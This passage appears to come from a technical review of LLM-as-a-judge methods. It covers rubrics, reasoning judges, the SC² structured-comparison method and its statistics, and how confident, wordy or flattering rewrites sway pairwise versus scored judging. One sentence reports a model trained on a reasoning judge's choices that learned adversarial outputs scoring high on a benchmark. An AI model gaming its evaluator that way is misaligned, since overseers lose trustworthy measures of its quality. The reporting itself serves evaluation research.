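The sample replies may help because, like a second candidate, they show how answers to a particular request vary. *Open Rubric System* (2026) extends this idea by writing criteria from the differences between the two replies being judged, then comparing them on each criterion.

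A rubric can be useful even if its writer never saw the replies. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write requirements for 1,147 difficult pairs from the instructions alone. The pairs carry human preference labels and come from existing collections such as HelpSteer3, according to *Rubricon* (2026). Judges did considerably better with the experts' rubrics than with ones written by models. The experts were apparently better than the models at telling from an instruction which requirements would matter.

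However, a list written by people may not be useful. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) tested checklists in both pairwise comparison and direct scoring, with one English dataset for each, and found that they did not always improve the evaluation. Even the items it classed as negative often overlapped with items people had written.

Rubrics may improve a judge's consistency more than its agreement with people. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge wrote one rubric per question and applied it to every pair of answers to that question. Its verdicts then changed with the order of the answers 16.1% less often. Feng and colleagues conclude that without a fixed rubric, a judge shifts its criteria from one pair to the next. A judge with a fixed but mistaken rubric would also be consistent,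 so the result doesn't show that the choices improved.

The order of items in a rubric can also affect the result, at least in direct scoring. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a description of each possible score and changed only the order of the descriptions. The top-ranked candidate changed on 15% to 41% of prompts. Scores also shifted with the order of the criteria when a prompt asked about several at once. A list of aspects might have a similar effect on a comparison, though Xu and colleagues did not test that.

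The 2023 result for listed aspects still holds for generic lists, which add little and can make the choice worse. The helpful rubrics contain something the judge would not have produced by itself.

### Models trained to reason

The 2023 results for chain-of-thought are a poor guide to newer models that are trained to reason before answering. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, used small Qwen 3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off. They kept the prompt the same and presented each pair from RewardBench in both orders. They also tested rubrics, written separately for each part of the benchmark, with the reasoning mode off. Agreement with the benchmark's preferences was:

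| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B, no reasoning | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, rubric | 87.3% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, no reasoning | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Qwen 3 4B, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

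Averaged over the four categories, reasoning raised the 4B model's agreement by 10.5 points and a rubric raised it by 4.9. Reasoning took a little under twice as much computation. Seven worked examples took about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points.

The gains from reasoning were largest on the reasoning tasks and the hard chat pairs, where a judge often has to find an error or reject a reply that is only superficially attractive. On ordinary chat, the 4B model had almost no room to improve and gained only one point, while the 1.7B model had more room and gained 6.6. The smallest model, at 0.6B, remained below 50% on hard chat and safety even with reasoning, so a judge needs some basic ability before reasoning can help it with difficult pairs.

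Rubrics were better than reasoning on safety for the two larger models. The safety rubrics define a correct refusal and penalise refusing harmless requests. A judge can't deduce this policy by thinking harder about two replies. On ordinary chat, where the standard is more obvious, the rubric lowered the 4B model's agreement by 2 points.

Reasoning may not bring similar gains on the helpfulness dialogues. RewardBench mostly contains pairs with a clear winner, while people often disagree about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. If neither reply contains an error, a judge that reasons for longer may find no further reason to prefer one.

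More reasoning also has less effect once a model already reasons. When Feng and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from low to medium to high, its choices became only slightly more consistent. Reasoning also doesn't make a judge safe to train against. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on the choices of a reasoning judge learned to produce adversarial outputs that earned high scores on a standard benchmark.

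## How does structured comparison work, and what does it add?

Structured comparison, which Yan and colleagues call SC², separates the description of two texts from the choice between them. A model writes several tables of the texts' similarities and differences, and a series of checks selects the table that contradicts itself least. The judge then reads this table along with the texts and picks the better text. This is meant to prevent the contradictions that can appear when a judge reasons step by step.

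### Building and checking the table

Yan and colleagues illustrate the method with two possible chatbot replies to a question about disability benefits. Suppose both replies explain how to apply, but only reply A names the qualifying medical conditions and only reply B gives a phone number.

SC² starts by having PaLM 2 list aspects to compare, such as "eligibility" and "how to apply". Generating new aspects for each pair takes a lot of computation, because the model samples several lists and keeps the one that agrees most with the others. Reusing the same five aspects for every pair requires no further computation to generate them.

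PaLM 2 then fills in a table with a row for each aspect and three columns:

| Aspect | Only reply A | Only reply B | Both replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Names the conditions that qualify | – | Eligibility depends on a medical condition |
| How to apply | – | Gives a phone number | Explain the application |

A faulty table might put "explains the application" under both "Only reply B" and "Both replies". A judge that relied on it would credit reply B with an advantage it doesn't have. PaLM 2 therefore writes eight tables, with some randomness, to raise the chance that at least one is free of such contradictions.

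The eight tables then enter a knockout tournament. A model compares them two at a time and keeps the more consistent one, so choosing the final table takes seven checks. A table is consistent if, in every row, the properties listed as shared don't overlap with those listed as unique to a text. The prompt for these checks includes worked examples written by experts.

Finally, the judge (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in these experiments) receives the two texts and the winning table. The rest of the prompt is close to the one used in direct prompting. The instructions allow the judge to use the table but don't require it.

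The checks test whether a table is consistent, not whether it is true. In the kitten example, PaLM 2 wrote in one rationale that Summary 2 mentions Giardia, although only Summary 1 does. A table that listed Giardia as unique to Summary 2 could still win the tournament because its columns would not overlap. The model that compares the tables is also given both summaries and might detect the mistake, but it is instructed to consider only consistency.

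### The formulas

Yan and colleagues describe SC² as three probability models applied in turn. The first produces the aspects, a. The second produces a table c, with a row cᵢ for each aspect:

P(c | a) ∝ ∏ l(cᵢ) × P(cᵢ | c₍<ᵢ₎, a)

Here P(cᵢ | c₍<ᵢ₎, a) is the probability that the model writes row i given the earlier rows, and l(cᵢ) is a positive number that is larger for more consistent rows. Suppose a model would write one single-row table with probability 0.02 and another with probability 0.01, and their consistency values are 1 and 4. The products are 0.02 and 0.04, so the formula ranks the second table higher even though the model is less likely to write it.

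SC² never computes these products. There are too many possible tables to consider, and Yan and colleagues did not trust a model to give reliable values for l. Instead, SC² samples a set C of eight tables and looks for

c* = argmax Σ l′(c, c′), summed over every other table c′ in C

where l′(c, c′) is 1 if table c is at least as consistent as table c′ and 0 otherwise, with ties broken at random. The sum is therefore the number of other tables that c beats. The third model makes the choice, argmax P(y | a*, c*), where y is the preferred text and a* is the chosen list of aspects.

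The probability that the model writes a given table affects only how often that table is sampled. SC² then chooses among the sampled tables by consistency alone, so it is a kind of best-of-n selection applied to tables instead of replies.

Finding the exact winner takes 56 checks, because each of the eight tables is compared with the seven others, while the knockout takes seven. Both methods find the same winner if the checks are transitive, but a language model's choices sometimes form cycles. Random errors also matter more in a knockout, because one lost check eliminates a table. If the most consistent table has a 90% chance of winning each check, it wins all three rounds 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with one time in eight for a table picked at random.

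### Why compare the tables instead of scoring them?

SC² uses pairwise comparison twice, first between tables and then between texts. Yan and colleagues compare the tables because they consider numerical scores from language models unreliable, and they cite earlier work on search ranking in which comparisons were more reliable. They did not test a version that scores each table for consistency, so their results don't show that comparing tables works better than scoring them. That version would take about the same amount of computation, since it needs eight scores instead of seven checks.

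Either result is plausible. Scoring might give several of the eight tables the top score, leaving them tied. But scoring may work better for judging consistency than for judging the quality of a summary. A summary can seem complete until you compare it with one that includes what it left out, whereas you can see an overlap between two columns by looking at a single table.

### Results on five datasets

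Yan and colleagues compared SC² with the simpler prompts from the previous section, including the majority vote over eight sampled answers, which they call self-consistency. Agreement with the preference labels, for SC² and for whichever of these baselines did best on each dataset, was:

| | GPT-3.5, best baseline | GPT-3.5, SC² | GPT-4, best baseline | GPT-4, SC² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 64.92% | 68.36% | 71.67% | 73.83% |
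| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 64.48% | 68.34% | 69.50% | 70.65% |
| Helpfulness | 60.60% | 63.20% | 64.00% | 66.60% |
| Harmlessness | 58.75% | 59.76% | 60.97% | 62.98% |
| TREC News | 50.55% | 52.95% | 61.82% | 64.73% |

SC² led in all ten comparisons, by an average of 2.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 2.2 with GPT-4. Self-consistency was the best baseline in seven of the ten.

The gain over direct prompting is larger, but simpler methods account for part of it. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 gained 7.4 points with SC² and 5.3 with self-consistency alone, so SC² added only 2.1 points, or about three-tenths of the total. On the helpfulness of chatbot replies, it gained 4.0 points with SC² and 1.4 with self-consistency, so SC² added 2.6 points, or about two-thirds. Step-by-step reasoning and voting therefore helped little on chatbot replies, where only the table made a sizeable difference.

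Each dataset has only about 250 pairs, so most of these leads amount to a handful of pairs. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 was right on five or six more pairs with SC² than with self-consistency. For a gain of that size to be statistically significant, SC² would have to be right on nearly every pair where the two methods led to different choices. Across all five datasets, GPT-4 with SC² was right on about 28 more of the roughly 1,300 pairs than the best baselines. That lead would be significant if the methods led to different choices on fewer than about 190 pairs, or 15% of the total.

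The evidence that SC² outperforms direct prompting is much stronger. Across the two sets of summaries, GPT-4 was right on 372 of 515 pairs with SC² and 338 with direct prompting. This difference would be statistically significant even if the two methods had led to different choices on half of the pairs.

SC² led every time, but this is weaker evidence than it may appear because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same pairs using tables from the same model. If only the five datasets count as separate tests, a method with no real advantage would still lead on all five about 3% of the time.

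Yan and colleagues also reported only the better of the two ways of choosing aspects. This slightly favours SC² over zero-shot chain-of-thought and self-consistency, which had only one version each. If the two versions were equally good, and the measured accuracy of each varied independently around the true value with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting the better one would add about 0.85 points on average, more than a third of a 2.2-point lead.

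Some averages in the paper don't match the figures they summarise. For GPT-4 with self-consistency, the average over the two sets of summaries should be 70.40%, but the paper gives 69.90%. The average for SC² is correct to within rounding, so its lead is about 1.85 points rather than the printed 2.35. For GPT-3.5 with SC², the paper gives an average of 68.55%, but the two results are 68.36% and 68.34%, which average 68.35%. These errors are small, but they matter because the differences between the methods are also small.

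### Longer texts

Yan and colleagues suggest that SC² may be especially useful for long texts. GPT-4's gains over direct prompting fit this idea. They were 12.7 points on TREC News and about 4 points on each set of chatbot dialogues, which are about a tenth as long.

However, chain-of-thought and voting also helped most on TREC News. SC² beat the best baseline by 2.9 points there and by 2.6 on helpfulness, so its advantage over other elaborate prompts barely depended on text length. A judge reading two long articles may need intermediate notes, but these results don't show that the notes have to be a table.

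### How much depends on the check?

Yan and colleagues tested what the check contributes by varying the number of tables on 100 pairs from each of two datasets. With one table there is nothing to compare, so the judge receives it unchecked, and accuracy was about the same as for the baselines. Accuracy rose with more tables and levelled off at eight.

They also tried three ways of selecting one of eight tables, on 100 Reddit pairs:

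| | Random pick | Knockout | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to a model | 1 | 7 | 56 |
| Accuracy | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

A table's structure therefore seems to help little by itself, with most of the benefit coming from selecting a good table. If so, SC² is more like self-consistency than it appears from its design, because both sample eight attempts and try to discard the bad ones. Self-consistency does this by choosing the most common answer, while SC² chooses a table before the judge answers.

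The evidence for this interpretation is thin, since the knockout led the random pick by only eight pairs. That lead is statistically significant if the two methods led to different choices on no more than about a dozen pairs, which is possible but not a safe assumption. Full search beat the knockout by only two pairs, which could easily be chance. It also required about five times as much input text, so the knockout is the sensible choice even if the difference is real.

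### The cost in calls

In the main results, SC² made more calls than self-consistency, which took eight per pair. If each table takes one call, SC² made 16 per pair (eight for tables, seven for checks and one for the final choice), plus any for proposing aspects.

Part of SC²'s lead could therefore come from making more calls. A fairer test would give both methods the same number. By the count above, eight calls would cover only four tables, three checks and a choice. Using so few tables might lower accuracy, which rose with the number of tables up to eight. Yan and colleagues describe SC² as effective without expensive use of language models, and the knockout does use 49 fewer calls per pair than a full search. A majority vote is still much simpler to set up.

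Yan and colleagues expect SC² to improve further if combined with self-consistency. For example, the judge could read the winning table and vote several times.

### A second model in the background

In the main results, SC² also used a second model. PaLM 2 wrote the tables and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 made the choice, while in the chain-of-thought baselines one model did everything. If PaLM 2's analysis included a difference that GPT-4 would have missed, it might have helped in any form, including an ordinary paragraph.

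A single table, also written by PaLM 2, left accuracy near the level of the baselines, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But using a second model could still explain part of the gain from selection. A better baseline would have PaLM 2 write eight ordinary comparisons, select the most consistent one through the same tournament, and give it to GPT-4. If SC² beat this baseline, the difference would be due to the table format.

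It is also unclear how much structured comparison would help a current judge. The judges of 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote at most a short explanation before choosing. A model trained to reason at length may already list the differences between two texts and correct its own contradictions. If it does, a table from another model might add little, or even introduce errors that the judge would not have made.

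None of these experiments used direct scoring, so they compare only ways of choosing between two texts. A table might help a judge that scores each text just as much as one that chooses.

### Do the tables help people?

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the tables help people make the same decisions. Three annotators considered each pair, and the analysis covers 96 pairs of helpful replies and 98 pairs of Reddit summaries. The annotators first chose the better text or declared a tie. They then saw an SC² table and could change their answers. Each answer earned 1 point if it matched the original label, 0 for a tie and −1 otherwise.

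Tables that had won a tournament of eight tended to move annotators towards the labelled answer, while unchecked tables could steer them away from it. No group reconsidered its answers without a table, so the study can't separate the effect of a good table from the effect of reconsidering. But reconsidering can't explain the difference between the two kinds of table, because annotators did it in both cases.

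Most annotators said the tables helped them understand the texts, and one said that "the table gives the concise comparison". Others complained that some entries were not factual, more often about unchecked tables but also about checked ones.

In the abstract of their 2024 conference paper, Yan and colleagues say that the checks significantly reduce hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up. Apart from the annotators' comments, the support for this claim is weak. Yan and colleagues measured automatically how much of the two texts a table covers and whether the texts support its contents, but the scores hardly differed between versions of SC². They suggest that such measures have trouble detecting made-up names and places. That may be right, but the size of any reduction is still unknown.

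### Similar methods on more judges

A much larger experiment found that describing differences before choosing often makes a judge worse. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *ReIFE*, tested 15 ways of prompting for a choice on 25 open models. SC² was not one of them, but three come close to its first steps. In one, the judge lists the detailed differences between the texts and then chooses. In the other two, it compares the texts aspect by aspect, either within one prompt or in a separate prompt for each aspect. The plain choice asks for no explanation at all. Average agreement with people was:

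| | LLMBar-Natural | LLMBar-Adversarial | MT-Bench | InstruSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain choice | 74.7% | 53.5% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% |
| Detailed differences | 71.2% | 49.5% | 69.2% | 61.8% | 62.9% |
| Aspects, one prompt | 69.6% | 40.8% | 70.5% | 62.4% | 60.8% |
| Aspects, separate prompts | 77.1% | 42.3% | 72.5% | 62.3% | 63.6% |

Comparing replies on each aspect in a separate prompt gave the best results of all 15 methods on LLMBar-Natural and MT-Bench, but it lowered the score on LLMBar-Adversarial by 11 points. This may be because a superficially appealing reply can win on several aspects, such as detail and tone, and lose only on following the instruction. A judge that counts the aspects each reply wins would then prefer it.

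All three methods also did about four points worse than a plain choice on the InstruSum summaries. This seems to conflict with the gains from SC² on summaries, but the three methods use a single unchecked analysis, and SC² with a single unchecked table was no better than the baselines. An analysis may help only after a model has selected a good one, which would explain both sets of results. But *ReIFE* doesn't test this, and its summaries differ from the Reddit ones because each has to follow a specific request.

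Stronger models did not reverse the result. When Liu and colleagues took the best model for each method, a plain choice reached 84.8%, detailed differences 83.2%, and the two aspect methods 78.0% and 82.0%. Self-consistency, a vote over nine sampled answers, averaged 66.2% across the 25 models, the same as a single plain choice.

PrePair, in which the judge analyses each text separately before comparing them, had the highest average, at 67.9%. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts*, similarly break each text down according to a concept before comparing the breakdowns in pairs. They describe this as turning the comparison from a reasoning problem into a pattern-recognition task. In SC², by contrast, PaLM 2 has both texts available when it writes a table. A judge that analyses the texts separately is less likely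 to copy a property from one to the other, but it may also leave out a detail that matters only because the other text lacks it.

### Adding more texts to the comparison

In *ReIFE*, a reference answer written by GPT-4o also raised the average from 66.2% to 67.7%. *Crowd Comparative Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by comparing the two candidates with many other replies to the same request.

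In their method, models of various sizes first write these extra replies. The judge compares each candidate with each extra reply and explains its verdicts. The method keeps only the explanations for comparisons the candidate lost, and a model rewrites them to remove the verdict. The judge then reads the remaining criticism, up to 16 explanations, before choosing between the two candidates.

In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a tweet whose writer is "thankful" for "wonderful people". Reply A answers "positive" but quotes words that aren't in the tweet, such as "grateful". Reply B answers only "Positive". An ordinary judge preferred A for its explanation. When the judge compared A with a third reply that also gave an explanation, it identified the false quotations, and given this criticism, it chose B. The error may have become easier to see because having an explanation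 no longer made A stand out.

With GPT-4o as the judge, agreement with the labels of five benchmarks was:

| | RewardBench | HelpSteer2 | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | EvalBias | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 85.2% | 66.1% | 82.1% | 66.3% | 68.5% | 73.6% |
| 16 listed criteria | 87.3% | 69.1% | 82.8% | 66.6% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Majority of 16 answers | 87.9% | 68.9% | 82.4% | 68.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
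| Extra replies | 91.8% | 70.6% | 83.6% | 70.4% | 85.0% | 80.3% |

The lead over a majority vote averages 3.6 points, but much of that comes from EvalBias, a benchmark of pairs designed to expose biases in judges. On the other four benchmarks the lead averages 2.2 points, about the same as SC²'s lead over its best baselines. The two methods also don't use equal compute, since keeping 16 explanations of a loss takes at least 16 comparisons and usually more, plus writing the extra replies and removing the verdicts.

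As with SC², the choice of which analyses to keep affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the explanations for comparisons that a candidate won, average agreement was 76.5%, about the same as for a majority vote. A random selection gave 78.6%, and keeping only the explanations for losses gave 79.2%. Removing the verdicts from the loss explanations raised agreement to 80.3%. They observed that explanations of a loss usually point to specific errors, while praise tends to be brief and general.

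SC² selects its tables for consistency. A table can be perfectly consistent while listing only obvious differences, and the tournament doesn't reward finding an important error. The results from extra replies suggest that checking for specific, relevant criticism might be more useful than checking for overlap, though nobody has compared the two on the same pairs.

The gains from extra replies also vary across judges. Average agreement rose by 8.7 points for Qwen 2.5 72B and by 3.5 for the 32B version. On HelpSteer2, whose labels come from human ratings of chatbot replies, agreement fell by 1.0 point for the 72B model and 0.2 for the 32B.

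## Does comparison make the judge more easily swayed by style?

Seeing two texts together makes small differences easier to notice, and many of those differences are matters of style. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether this misleads judges, using three distractor features: a confident tone, wordy academic phrasing and flattery. They call a judge distracted if one of these features changes its verdict even though the text meets the stated criterion, p, as well as before. If x is the request, y is a reply and y_f is the same reply with the feature added, this means

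R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p), although p(y) = p(y_f)

where R is the judge's evaluation, either a score or a preference. The judges were two small and two large open models from the Llama and Qwen families. They scored replies from 1 to 7 and compared each pair in both orders.

### Rewriting the losing reply

On MT-Bench, each judge first evaluated the original pair. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the reply that the judge had liked less, with instructions to change only the tone and to keep every fact, figure and error. A plain statement that 15 people boarded a bus, for example, became "indisputable". The judge then evaluated the pair again. It switched to the rewritten reply on the following shares of pairs:

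| | Confident, comparing | Confident, scoring | Wordy, comparing | Wordy, scoring | Flattering, comparing | Flattering, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.3% | 9.5% | 31.0% | 8.0% | 34.0% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.5% | 7.0% | 39.0% | 12.0% | 32.0% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0% | 11.0% | 35.5% | 9.0% | 37.5% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.5% | 8.5% | 35.2% | 8.0% | 36.0% | 10.2% |

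On average, judges flipped about 35% of the time when comparing and 9% when scoring. Larger judges were not consistently harder to sway. The 70B Llama model flipped more often than the 3B one when comparing, while the larger Qwen model flipped less often than the smaller one.

A flip isn't necessarily an error, because the judge's first preference may have been wrong, and people might also prefer the rewritten reply. o3-mini is a much stronger model than those that wrote the MT-Bench answers, so its versions may be better written in ways other than tone. Having o3-mini paraphrase replies without changing their tone would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone.

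Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on 400 requests with formatting rules that a program can check, such as using bullet points or including a keyword. For each request, GPT-4 wrote a reply that followed all the rules, then made a second version by adding a distractor feature. The judges were told to consider only the formatting, so the correct verdict was a tie. Direct scoring gave both versions the same score in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise comparison produced a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3%, although the prompt allowed ties.

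### Robust or merely insensitive?

Scores might rarely flip because style doesn't affect them, or because hardly anything does. A judge that gave every reply a 7 would never flip and would tie on all the equal pairs.

The equal pairs also make scoring look good because a reply that follows every rule should already score close to the maximum of 7. A confident tone then has little room to raise the score, though it can still decide a comparison.

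The two formats also defined a tie differently. In a comparison, the judge had to choose the tie option, while in scoring it only had to give both replies the same score. Tripathi and colleagues describe their scores as probability-weighted, but two different texts almost never get exactly the same weighted score, so the tie rates must come from whole-number or rounded scores. A fairer test would also count a comparison as a tie when the judge is almost equally likely to choose either reply.

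Rounding also affects how often preferences flip. Suppose scoring responds to every difference, in quality or style, a quarter as strongly as comparison does. If the preferred reply leads by 0.6 in a comparison and a confident tone adds 0.8 to the other reply, the preference flips. In scoring, the lead is 0.15 and the tone adds 0.2, so unrounded scores flip too. But if both replies round to 6 before and after the change, they stay tied. Weak sensitivity alone can therefore explain why whole-number scores rarely flip, but not why weighted scores, which aren't rounded, would rarely flip. If the 9% figure comes from weighted scores, as the description of the method suggests, scoring probably gives style less weight relative to quality than comparison does.

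The rewritten replies were not always equal to the originals. One request about Arctic weather forbids the words "yes" and "no", but the confident version calls the region "no place for the faint of heart". A judge that gave both versions the same score would miss the broken rule, and one that preferred the confident version would make a worse mistake. This single example doesn't show how common such errors were.

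### Deliberately worse replies

Another test measured accuracy, which can help distinguish a robust judge from an insensitive one. Each request had three formatting rules. GPT-4 wrote one reply that followed all three and others that broke one, two or three, then made the faulty replies sound more confident. The two large models judged the replies.

Without the confident tone, the judge usually identified the better reply in both formats, especially when the worse reply broke several rules. The tone made comparison much less accurate, mostly when the worse reply broke only one or two rules, but it hardly changed the accuracy of scoring.

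An insensitive judge could not have done this, because it required giving the two replies different scores. The result is the best evidence that scoring can be robust to style. But the task suits scoring unusually well, since a judge can check for bullet points or a keyword without seeing another reply. A confident tone may be harder to resist when judging whether a summary covers what matters.

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a change of tone could raise a model's position on a leaderboard. They ranked the six MT-Bench models by Elo rating, which turns wins and losses into a number for each competitor. Under direct scoring, the reply with the higher score counted as the winner. They then made the replies of the three lowest-ranked models sound more confident and recalculated the ratings. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, those models rose considerably under pairwise comparison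 and less under direct scoring.

Scoring produced the more stable leaderboard, but it was less accurate. Its three lowest-ranked models were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, although GPT-4 was the strongest of the six. Under comparison, the three lowest were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The sizes of the shifts are also hard to compare because the two tests changed the replies of different models.

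### Replies that look better than they are

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured accuracy on a wider range of replies. They used LLMBar-Adversarial, whose worse replies are superficially appealing, and the ordinary chat pairs in RewardBench. Scores were probability-weighted on both, so ties are not a problem. Agreement with the human labels was:

| | Adversarial, scoring | Adversarial, comparing | Ordinary, scoring | Ordinary, comparing |
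|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

All four judges were more accurate when comparing replies on ordinary pairs and when scoring them on adversarial pairs. But GPT-3.5 did better by scoring on adversarial pairs mostly because it was insensitive to the differences between replies. It chose the wrong reply almost two-thirds of the time when comparing, so it was clearly drawn to superficial appeal, and it did little better than chance when scoring. Prometheus-2-7B showed the same pattern, with 39.2% accuracy when comparing and 48.9% when scoring. GPT-4, by contrast, had to recognise which replies were better to reach 82.8% when scoring.

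With stronger judges, comparison may do less to increase the influence of style. GPT-4o's results for comparison and scoring on the adversarial pairs differ by only six pairs out of 319, and Shi and colleagues found that the two formats performed about equally well on the same dataset with OpenAI models. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is unclear, because Jeong and colleagues give two figures for its plain comparison on these pairs, 48.6% and 61.4%, and the second equals its scoring result.

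Judges often choose the worse reply even after identifying its flaws. Jeong and colleagues had a judge explain the strengths and weaknesses of both replies, then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the worse reply's flaws but gave them too little weight.

This may be why asking for reasoning doesn't help. Chain-of-thought lowered comparison's accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 0.6 to 5.0 points for all four judges in the table. Tripathi and colleagues left chain-of-thought for future work, but these results suggest it would not have removed the effect they found. Models trained to reason may differ, since reasoning helped Jayarao and colleagues' judges a lot on hard chat pairs.

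### Analysing each reply alone

As a remedy, Jeong and colleagues propose PrePair, the method that did well on adversarial pairs in Shi and colleagues' tests. The judge first looks for flaws in each reply separately, so that the other reply doesn't influence the analysis, and then chooses directly between the two.

In one case, a user asks for an example of artificial intelligence. One reply describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room, and the other lists many uses, from self-driving cars to fraud detection. When GPT-3.5 used ordinary chain-of-thought to compare the replies, it chose the list for its breadth. When it first analysed the list alone, it noted that the user had asked for a single example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

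On the adversarial pairs, PrePair raised accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5, from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 77.7% to 80.9% for GPT-4. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 percentage points. The paper reports an average improvement of 24.48% across six judges, relative to each judge's original accuracy, which is an average gain of about 11 percentage points.

PrePair seems to help the weaker judges because it hides the other reply while they analyze each one. In a control condition where judges wrote the same kind of analysis with both replies in view, GPT-4o-mini reached only 68.7% and GPT-3.5 only 37.6%. GPT-4o, however, scored exactly the same in the control as with PrePair.

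Having the judge write criteria for each request before it compares the replies can help about as much as having it consider each reply separately. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 53.9% when it wrote criteria first, almost the same as with PrePair, and to 58.3% with both methods combined. By reminding the judge of the task, specific criteria may make it less likely to choose a reply for its general appeal.

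On the ordinary replies in MT-Bench, PrePair lowered agreement with people by 2.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and made little difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It also takes three calls per pair instead of one, although a judge ranking many replies can write each analysis once and reuse it. On the adversarial pairs, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were still slightly more accurate with plain scoring than with PrePair, so PrePair recovers only part of the accuracy these two models lose when they compare replies instead of scoring them.

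### Newer judges and other features

Recent evidence suggests that length sways judges less than it once did, at least on chatbot replies. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's choice was about 0.01 or less for every judge. These differences in length occurred naturally, though, and a reply rewritten to sound learned is a harder test.

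Length had a much larger effect on summaries. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs that had a winner, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article, the figure fell to 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because a longer summary can include more facts, but the study had no human labels to check this against. It also had no scoring condition, so it can't show whether comparison made the preference stronger.

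The most direct recent test of both formats uses speech instead of text. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six speech judges, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, by changing one property of a recording at a time. It counted a tie as half a win. Given two sentences with the same meaning, the judges preferred the more richly worded one 71% of the time when comparing them, but showed no consistent preference when scoring them. People preferred it only 55% of the time, which was not clearly different from chance. Adding silence to the plainer sentence did not make it win, so the length of the recording alone does not explain the judges' preference.

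One of these judges gave a recording the same score before and after it was made louder, but preferred the louder version when comparing the two. One would expect this if comparison reveals small differences that a coarse score hides. But scoring was also swayed by style, since the speaker's emotion significantly affected the scores of four of the five judges that Huo and colleagues tested for this.

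People can share a judge's bias toward a distractor feature. In the same experiment, people preferred the louder recording 61% of the time, slightly more than the judges did (58%). If people and judges favor the same irrelevant features, comparison could raise agreement between them without improving the judgments.

Some biases appear in both comparison and scoring. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found that most judges favoured English answers over answers in other languages, even when the prompt told them to ignore the language. They tested only comparisons, but earlier studies had found that judges also give higher scores to answers in widely used languages, so this bias is not a reason to prefer scoring.

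Comparison may also reduce the influence of style. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) suggest that when a judge scores a reply on several qualities, one familiar stylistic feature can raise all the scores. Making the judge choose a winner on each of five qualities forces it to consider them separately. In their experiment, this reduced judges' bias towards or against their own replies by 31.5% on average. But the paper describes the baseline as scoring in one place and as a single choice in another, so the improvement may come from splitting the judgment into five parts rather than from replacing scores with choices.

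### Why comparison can help and mislead

The results fit together if comparison makes a judge more sensitive to all differences, whether or not they are relevant. Suppose the better reply leads by q in quality, and a distractor feature in the worse reply is worth b to the judge. If the judge's error follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it prefers the better reply with probability

Φ((q − b) / σ)

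In the earlier example of two summaries, where q was 0.3, comparison was right 77% of the time and scoring was right 66% of the time. If the worse summary has a confident tone worth 0.6, these figures fall to 23% and 34%. The tone is worth the same in both formats, but comparison has less random error, so it picks the confident summary more often.

Lower error thus moves accuracy away from 50%, up if quality outweighs style and down if style outweighs quality. This matches GPT-3.5's results, where accuracy was further from 50% with comparison than with scoring on both kinds of pairs.

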